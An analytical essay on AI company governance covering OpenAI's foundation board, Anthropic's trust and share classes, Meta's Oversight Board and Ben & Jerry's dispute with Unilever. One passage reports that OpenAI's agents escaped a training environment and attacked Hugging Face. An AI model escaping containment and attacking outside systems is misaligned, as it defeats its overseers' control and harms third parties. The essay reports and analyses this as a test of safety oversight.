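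Christiano's appointment did little to change the board's overall balance. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both the Foundation's board and the company's in July. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. The report calls having two separate directors the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI timed Christiano's appointment to limit the damage from the attack on Hugging Face. It doesn't prove that motive, and the approaching deadline is enough to explain the timing.

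The overlap matters because the Foundation's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors. Suppose the nine shared directors approve a reckless launch as members of the company's board. As Foundation directors, the same nine would then have to decide whether to remove themselves from the company's board. Kolter and Christiano could object, but they would lose the vote nine to two. Not For Private Gain warns that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless".

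Sharing directors does help the nonprofit's board know what the company is planning, whereas a completely separate board might be as poorly informed as DeepMind's outside advisers were. But Kolter has the right to attend the company's meetings and see its documents without being on its board, and OpenAI could give the same right to several more nonprofit directors.

OpenAI responds that Christiano and the committee strengthen its oversight. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said Christiano's experience and technical judgement would help, and the Foundation said it benefits from "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It also credited the attorneys general with strengthening its governance. These statements explain why Christiano is useful, but not why nine of the 11 directors need to serve on both boards. The shared directors must take annual training on their separate duties,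 provided by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is better than the plan OpenAI first proposed. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also serve on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but it decides who counts as independent.

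Personal investments add to the concern. *OpenAI Report Card* cites trial documents showing that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held equity in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the California agreement. Altman's stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI exceeded $2 billion. Directors without such interests therefore need to examine the contracts closely, and the public can't check whether they did. The holdings don't prove that OpenAI overpaid or bought the wrong chips.

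The Hugging Face attack was the first major test of the new safety oversight. OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment, so the committee's power to halt releases would not alone have prevented the attack. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and could have asked how well the company contained systems it was still training. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general is investigating the incident, which might reveal what the committee knew beforehand. The agreements do not require the committee to publish its decisions, so outsiders otherwise have little way to judge how often it demands changes or what it allows.

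### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk asked a court to enforce OpenAI's original purpose instead of leaving that to the attorneys general. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left the board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had broken a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated money or property for its intended charitable purpose. He also accused them of unjustly enriching themselves and accused Microsoft of helping. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and direct the damages to charity.

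OpenAI replied that Musk's donations came without conditions and that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It also argued that he was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had founded in 2023. Musk's motives may well have been mixed, but he could still be right that OpenAI broke its promises.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

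The verdict form asked the jury only about the deadline, according to The Decoder (2026). The jury therefore didn't decide the main questions: whether Musk's exchanges with the founders had created a charitable trust, whether the later restructuring broke it, and whether anyone had enriched themselves unfairly. OpenAI won the case without a ruling on whether its conversion was lawful.

Deadlines for filing suit make it harder for donors to challenge amoral drift, especially when a charity changes gradually. OpenAI's conversion took six years, from 2019 to 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little evidence that the nonprofit was losing control, but waiting for clearer evidence risked missing the deadline. Deadlines are still useful because investors and employees need to know that a court won't undo a company's structure many years later.

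The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to focus narrowly on when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won, there would probably be a new trial before any decision about the charity. His companies also have a separate case against OpenAI, which Reuters reports will go before a Texas jury in March 2027, but it concerns competition between chatbots.

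Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. The attorneys general are in a stronger position. They didn't take part in Musk's lawsuit, so the verdict doesn't bind them, and California's agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having given accurate and complete information. Bonta's office also reserved all its rights in the agreement, so it could still bring its own case.

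## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

California and Delaware bargained over the powers of OpenAI's nonprofit after investors had already put tens of billions of dollars into the company. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, tried to settle who would control their company much earlier. Unlike DeepMind's founders, they never sold control, so they could write the rules themselves. In 2023, as they closed the Series C funding round, they amended the company's charter to create a special class of stock and gave it to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Later investors knew when they invested that the trust would eventually choose most of the directors.

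### The trustees

Stockholders normally elect the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) and can replace any who give up too much profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that Anthropic kept the PBC form but let trustees elect a growing number of its directors.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust's stock pays no dividends and the trustees can't sell it, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, they would lose nothing if a delay cost the company money.

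According to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), the trust had four members for its five positions in late October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may not be a fault, since someone who has run a central bank could withstand pressure better than a machine learning researcher. But these trustees would depend on other people to tell them how dangerous a model is.

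The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Stockholders have no vote on who becomes a trustee, though the founders helped select the first ones. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

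Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who owns no shares can still hope for a well-paid job there, and the rules on financial interests may do little to address that incentive.

The trust is a purpose trust. Under its agreement, Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce it. They can probably sue only if the trustees break the trust's rules, not whenever the trustees cost them money.

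### How the trust gained its seats

Anthropic tied the trust's board seats to time and funding milestones, which probably made the idea easier for early investors to accept. Under that schedule, the trust could elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three of five from November, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critical reading of the charter that AI Lab Watch also published. The board later grew to seven directors, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

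The trust did not always use this right. The forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed the directors as of early October. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, held three of the trust's four seats. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held the other three board seats. The trust therefore had half of the sitting directors instead of a majority, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. For at least four months, the trustees lacked the majority that Anthropic had promised them, though finding a good director takes time.

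### Changing the trust

According to Anthropic's description, quoted by AI Lab Watch, "failsafe" provisions allow a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Trustees choose their own successors, so without these provisions nobody else could remove trustees who became incompetent or pursued a private agenda. But stockholders might also use the provisions against trustees who were doing their job at the stockholders' expense.

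In October 2026 loops looked for such an override in the company's charter and found none. Turning the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stockholders. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which could commit the trust to appointing directors in a particular way, was not public either. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque and noted that Anthropic had not disclosed its rules.

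Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special voting share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third facing election in any year. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

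### Five classes of shares

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026. It then asked stockholders to approve a new class of shares that would give its founders control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19.

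Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| F | A company that the founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
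| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic sells. An investor who bought a tenth of the Class A shares would get about 5% of the vote. Someone who bought every Class A and Class N share would be entitled to all of Anthropic's profits but couldn't elect any directors.

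Anthropic's Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a pension fund that bought Amazon's stake would get votes that Amazon does not have. OpenAI also has shares called Class N, but they give the OpenAI Foundation its control.

Seven founders belong to the company that holds the Class F share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann is not one of them, although Anthropic says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

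Class E could decide a serious conflict, though it looks minor. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023 but defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would have a formal say in a similar dispute. They might well support the trustees, since many joined because of the company's mission. But many also own ordinary shares, and a long delay could reduce their value.

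### Who chooses the seven directors

Anthropic states in its filing that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Ortutay, reporting for the Associated Press, described the trust's control as weaker. The trust alone elects three directors. Stockholders elect another three in the general vote, where the founders have a majority. The trust nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

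Both descriptions are accurate. Four of the seven seats belong to Class T, and the founders cannot put their own candidate in any of them without the trust. But the trust needs the committee's agreement to fill one of the four, which is why the claim is qualified with "generally". Acting alone, the trust and the founders can each be sure of choosing only three directors, one short of a majority. The trust therefore elects a majority according to the seats' legal classification, but in practice it can do so only if the committee cooperates.

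Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose its board nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company". KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the nominating committee, which limits the trust's choice of a fourth director.

The arrangement also restrains the founders. They can fill the seventh seat only with someone the trust has nominated, and they need the trust's agreement to remove a director in that seat who starts voting against them. If both sides accept only a candidate they have confidence in, the seventh director could be the most independent person on the board, but the seat stays empty if they can't agree on anyone.

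### If the trustees wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful new model. The trustees believe it needs six more months of testing, but management plans to release it in two weeks.

The trustees first have to learn about the problem. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Letting customers use a model on Anthropic's own servers may not count as a transfer. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, so they would probably hear about an important release, but from the people who wanted to go ahead with it.

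It is unclear whether the trustees could forbid a model's release if management refused their advice to wait. Bilanz says the trust can block important company decisions, but Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board. If the trustees have no veto, they have to work through the directors.

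Directors don't take orders from the people who elected them, and a director elected by the trust could honestly conclude that releasing the model does more good than waiting. But if the trust's three directors agree with the trustees and get the board to vote on a delay, and the three directors elected by the founders oppose it, the result depends on the seventh seat.

| Seventh director | Vote on delaying | What happens |
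|---|---|---|
| Supports the trustees | 4–3 in favour | Management must wait, unless the founders and employees overrule the trust |
| Supports management | 4–3 against | The release goes ahead |
| Seat is vacant | 3–3 | The proposal fails, or the chief executive breaks the tie, and the release goes ahead |

If one of the trust's own three directors had voted with management, the trustees could have replaced that director and asked for another vote. They can replace the seventh director only if the nominating committee consents, and a committee the founders control would have little reason to agree. Finding a replacement could also take more than two weeks, and by then the model would already be in use.

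The last row assumes that management can release a model without the board's approval. If Anthropic required approval for every major release, a tied vote would block the release instead of allowing it, unless the chief executive could break the tie. This requirement would therefore strengthen the trust considerably without giving it another board seat.

Even a 4–3 victory might not last. The founders could try to persuade employees to join them in overruling the trust. Staff could also threaten to resign, and Google, which owns a large stake in Anthropic and runs a rival lab, would be an obvious place for them to go.

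### Investors who are also suppliers

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private sale. Zinner reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of Class N shares in the private sale. Five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Amazon, another major supplier, did not take part, but it had invested earlier. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%.

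The exhibits to Anthropic's October filing include a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon held more than 12% in total a month later, so the cap presumably covers something narrower than its total holding.

None of these companies can vote on ordinary matters, but their contracts give them other kinds of influence. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A lender with that right can make a delay expensive even without a board seat, because postponing a model could lower revenue and reduce the money Google provides. The private sale reduced this dependence a little. Google paid about $10 billion for its new shares at once, and the conditional financing it still had to offer fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

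Broadcom supplies computing equipment and has offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, through notes, to pay the rent on it. The notes charge 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Deferring payment leaves Anthropic more cash in the early years but makes it more dependent on strong sales later.

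The computing contracts may put more pressure on Anthropic than its shareholders do. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, 2026, or roughly $194 million a day. Anthropic would still owe this money if it delayed one model by six months, though not all of it would be wasted, since the same chips can run older models or test the new one.

On the other hand, the listing raised money that would let Anthropic wait longer. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing. With the proceeds added, Anthropic could pay the year's commitments more than three times over, even without any revenue. The company is at much greater financial risk over a longer period, because its commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it has to keep growing quickly to pay for them.

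Google's interests don't all favour speed, because its Gemini models compete with Claude. Suppose Anthropic were the invented lab and Google its close rival. The delay would cost Anthropic $7 billion, and Google's 13.4% share of that loss would be about $940 million. But $4 billion of Anthropic's loss would come from customers moving to Google, so Google would gain about $3 billion overall. Google might then welcome caution from Anthropic, though not necessarily for safety reasons.

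Zinner points out that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The suppliers also need Anthropic to succeed so that it can pay them. They would suffer if an accident ruined the company, which gives them some reason to want safe models, but they would bear little of the harm to everyone else.

### The benefit fund and the founders' wealth

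A month before the listing, Anthropic promised to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund would donate to charities and might also support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lost their jobs to automation. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), from a machine-run news site, adds that Anthropic described further steps of 2% but didn't state their starting point. The announcement also left out who would govern the fund and which class of shares it would hold.

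Five percent of Anthropic was worth about $48 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. It would be worth $75 billion at $1.5 trillion, which KSL gave as the expected value at listing. The 5% is five times the percentage Google promised in 2004 and about a fifth of the OpenAI Foundation's percentage.

The fund doesn't give anyone new power over a release. If it holds shares, the people running it could come to favour early releases, like the charity in the earlier example. Kahn notes that the fund is separate from the trust. This separation is valuable because trustees responsible for $75 billion of Anthropic stock would have a financial interest in the company.

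The founders have also committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. If the share price fell by 1%, a founder with $20 billion of stock would lose $200 million, but only $40 million of that would be money the founder planned to keep. The delay would still cost the founder something, so the pledge doesn't reverse the incentive. But it may weaken the incentive, because people who will keep $4 billion are unlikely to risk a catastrophe for another $40 million. They could have stronger motives that the pledge doesn't affect, such as the charities' need for money or a belief that Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful companies.

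The founders can also give shares away without losing control. The Class F share has no economic value, so they can keep 50.1% of the general vote after donating everything else they own. Rijo found that Dario Amodei also votes the shares belonging to two charities. This is useful if the founders are the best guardians of the mission, because they can be generous without letting outside investors take over, but if they aren't, their donations don't limit their power.

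### The arguments over founder control

Anthropic argues that its founders and trustees can protect the mission from stockholders who want faster returns. In its filing, the company called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". People familiar with the plan told The Information that the special share was meant to insulate the founders from outside pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). The structure is very strong on this point, because ordinary stockholders can't vote the founders out and a hostile bidder can't gain control by buying shares on the market.

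*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that this could protect long-term research but objects that it leaves a small group to decide how safe Claude must be, who may use it and for what. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley can sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and still fail to ask the right questions about it. She expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. There is little precedent, because the other publicly traded PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller.

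The critics have the better argument about competition, the pressure that has mattered most so far. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, its leaders cited competitors and a lack of regulation, not impatient stockholders. Giving those leaders more votes does not protect the mission if they decide that rivals have made a safeguard impractical. Only the trust could check them, and it needs the seventh director to do so.

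However, the founders' power has some value for safety. Without it, ordinary stockholders would elect three directors and might gain influence over the nominating committee. The founders also accepted a serious commercial risk in the dispute with the Pentagon, while directors answering to the stock market might have settled. Whether Anthropic is safer with founders in control therefore depends on who would replace them, and on whether the trust can restrain them when they are wrong.

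A stock market listing could make that easier to judge. Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who doubts the trust's power over everyday decisions, told Ortutay that investors' questions will bring out much more information, which could be as powerful as the formal structure. Investors will ask mostly about risks that could cost them money, but those risks include lawsuits over dangerous models and government investigations.

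### What the trust has done

The trust's best-known decisions are appointments. It has put experienced outsiders on the board, and the trustees added Bernanke in July 2026 and Stubbs in October. In October the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, who both held seats filled by the trust. The committee is a natural place for the trust's directors to examine a release, though it may not have the power to stop one.

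There is no public report of the trustees removing a director, blocking a model or openly criticising the company. By the time Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but the advice the trustees gave on that decision is not public. They may have agreed with it, or objected in private and lost.

The silence is hard to interpret, because trustees who regularly persuaded management to be more careful might leave no more public trace than trustees who always deferred to it. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are from OpenAI. But unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they have no publicly confirmed power to halt a release, and the company and its stockholders are the ones who can enforce the trust.

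## Two parent companies that signed binding agreements: Meta and Unilever

DeepMind's founders never got their independent board, and Google could close its advisory panels whenever it liked. Two other large companies signed binding agreements that gave up some of their authority. Facebook, now Meta, created an Oversight Board that can overrule it on individual posts. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that an independent board would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. Neither agreement concerned AI safety, but both have been through serious public disputes, so their weaknesses are easier to see than those of Anthropic's trust, whose trustees have never openly opposed the company.

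### What binds Meta

The Oversight Board took its first cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can also refer hard cases. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for example, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees.

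The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or practices. Meta has to answer these recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. In 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but Meta declined.

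Between 2020 and 2025 the board made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is high for advice that Meta was free to ignore, but a clearer label on a warning screen counts as much in this figure as a change that would make Meta lose users or political support. Meta could therefore reach 75% while refusing most of the important recommendations.

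A user who wins a case has no obvious way to make Meta comply through the courts. Meta's main reason to obey is that anyone can check whether the post is still there. The board is weaker when it needs information that only Meta has. In 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Facebook had told the board that the system affected a small number of decisions, but it covered millions of users.

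Meta, then called Facebook, picked the first four co-chairs of its Oversight Board and chose the other original members with them. Since then, a committee of the board has selected candidates and the trustees of a separate trust have appointed them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for an unwelcome ruling. Meta appointed the first trustees, so it had a lot of influence at the start, but it can't simply replace a member who votes against it.

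### A trust that can run out of money

The same trust pays for the board. Facebook promised the trust $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million later. *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board* explains that these contributions are irrevocable and the trust can spend them only on running and overseeing the board. Meta therefore can't punish a ruling by taking money back, whereas Alphabet could have punished an independent DeepMind by cutting its budget.

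But Meta can decide not to give the Oversight Board more money. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). TechYes' *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) cites a report that Meta reduced the funding early in 2026 and planned further cuts for the next two years. In May Meta added $13 million, which would last about five months at the 2024 rate. The board's co-chair, Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that this secured the board's operations through 2028. Meta has not promised to support the board after that.

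A permanent endowment would have solved this problem. If the trust's investments earned 4% a year after inflation, $750 million would pay for a $30 million budget indefinitely. Meta earned that much in less than five days in 2024. Paying in instalments lets Meta reconsider its funding if the board performs badly, but the board's members know that Meta will be reconsidering it.

### The January 2025 changes

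On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would replace independent fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and other users rate them. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech. These were probably its most important changes to content moderation since the board began work, and it didn't need the board's approval for any of them. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to assess their effects on human rights.

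Meta had not broken its agreement, because the board's binding power covers only particular posts. Meta still writes the general rules, and it can change the outcome of future cases by changing the rules the board applies. There are reasonable arguments for this division. Meta has to answer to users and governments for its products, and fact-checkers make mistakes. The board sees some benefits for free expression in Community Notes, but FinanzNachrichten (2026) reports that it warned Meta in September about abandoning independent fact-checks, as the company prepared to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries.

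The Oversight Board can order a post restored, but its ruling may also come too late if the post was removed just before an election. A dispute in October 2026 exposed this limit. Meta had removed content linked to Brazil's election and to "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The Board's co-chairs responded with a public statement about the account and upcoming elections (Oversight Board, 2026).

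### What Unilever signed

Unilever gave up more than Meta did. Like Google in 2014, it wanted to win over a company that cared about more than the price. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield had founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign on social issues. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing by the company's charity and independent directors, argues that Unilever's lawyers designed the governance terms to set its bid apart. It quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

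*Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022) reproduces the merger agreement. The agreement set the Ben & Jerry's board at 11 members: seven independent directors, two directors named by the firm Meadowbrook Lane, one named by Unilever, and the chief executive. The independent directors could lose one of their seven votes and still have a majority. Each year they chose the candidates for their own seats, and Unilever had to elect those candidates. Unilever also agreed not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

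Ben & Jerry's board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the Ben & Jerry's name. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, and could replace the chief executive after consulting the board.

Unilever also committed at least $1.1 million a year to the charitable work and gave the Foundation a one-time grant of $5 million, according to Workforce. The Foundation's later income depended on how much ice cream the company sold. Ben & Jerry's (2025) puts Unilever's total contribution since 2000 at more than $70 million, or about $2.8 million a year.

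Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. They apparently had little need to for two decades. The independent directors say that during that time they prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients, which suggests that the board had real influence over ordinary business decisions.

### Sales in the occupied territories

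In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Several American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares or reduced their business with the company. Some of Unilever's investors then sued, arguing that it should have warned them about the board's July 2020 decision. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that the judge disagreed, because Unilever kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott.

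Unilever used that control in 2022 to sell the Israeli business to the local licensee, Avi Zinger, who could keep selling the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's board asked a court to stop the transfer (*Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc*, 2022), but the judge refused in August, according to the partisan legal blog Legal Insurrection (2022).

The case centered on an overlap in the agreement. Unilever controlled financial decisions, such as selling a business, but the board controlled the licensing of the brand's name and decided where its values allowed it to trade. Each side could therefore cite a power it really had. The decision to release an AI model would create the same overlap, since it concerns both safety and revenue.

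The two sides settled in December 2022. According to the Foundation's filing, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority, give $5 million to organisations chosen with the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and pay $20 million over at least ten years to a group supporting Palestinian farmers. According to the filing, Unilever then blocked some of the chosen recipients, including Human Rights Watch, and missed payments to the farmers' group.

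### Blocked statements and the chief executive

The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members over the statement. The board later alleged that Unilever had also stopped a post for Trump's inauguration because it named him. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's. It said it had made "concerted efforts to resolve issues" with the board (Fortune, 2025). In court, the defence also argued that the parent company had ultimate authority and that the social mission had to be nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

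What Ben & Jerry's said about the war could affect sales of Unilever's other products, such as Dove soap and Knorr soup. Fortune (2024) reported that Unilever was losing sales in Indonesia and other Muslim-majority countries because of anger over the war, and that it had lost American investors because of the earlier boycott. Unlike the Ben & Jerry's board, Unilever's managers had a duty to consider the company's other products.

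The chief executive, David Stever, had to satisfy both the board and Unilever. The filing says that his performance review criticised him for "repeatedly acquiesc[ing]" to the board, and that in March 2025 Unilever gave the board four days to respond to its plan to replace him. Unilever says that he resigned voluntarily. The court has not decided which account is right, but the dispute shows why the right to replace a chief executive matters. The board could forbid him to do certain things, but it depended on him and his staff to publish anything.

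### The move to Magnum

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping 19.9% of the shares. According to the filing, Magnum had told investors that the special governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change. About a week after the separation, Ben & Jerry's introduced a nine-year limit for directors that counted years already served. Mittal, who had joined the board in 2007, had to leave. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

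Magnum says that term limits are normal good governance and that it wants to preserve the mission. Nine-year limits are common for independent directors, and a board that chooses its own successors can become insular. But Unilever had operated for 25 years without this limit, and Magnum introduced it during a lawsuit brought by the people it disqualified. The directors argue that disqualifying them amounted to removing them. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has since accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct. She is suing both companies for defamation.

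Money became a second source of pressure. The parent company says an audit of the Foundation found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, and that it would resume funding if the trustees accepted reforms, including term limits for themselves. The Foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing and that nobody has given it the full report. Both could be true, because a charity can have poor controls without misusing money. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after the parent company had cut off its funding and evicted its three staff, the Foundation announced it would close at the end of the year.

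### The August 2026 ruling

On August 21 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports his view that the agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. He therefore dismissed most of the claims about how Ben & Jerry's operates, without a trial on whether Unilever had silenced it.

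The agreement gave the independent directors authority over the mission but, on this reading, no general right to defend it in court. This seems inconsistent with the announcement in 2000 that two directors could sue. Meadowbrook Lane had two seats, so the right may have belonged to the directors who held them, though the announcement didn't identify the two.

The independent directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims about missed payments continue. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the Foundation. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have experience in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice, so they may sincerely protect the mission. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy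 hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had appointed the new directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

### Lessons for an AI company

Suppose the invented lab belonged to a large parent company and had a safety board with the Oversight Board's powers. The board could order the lab to hold back one model for six months. But the parent could then weaken the rules for judging models, and the board would have to apply the weaker rules to the next one. OpenAI's safety committee is better protected against this because it can halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

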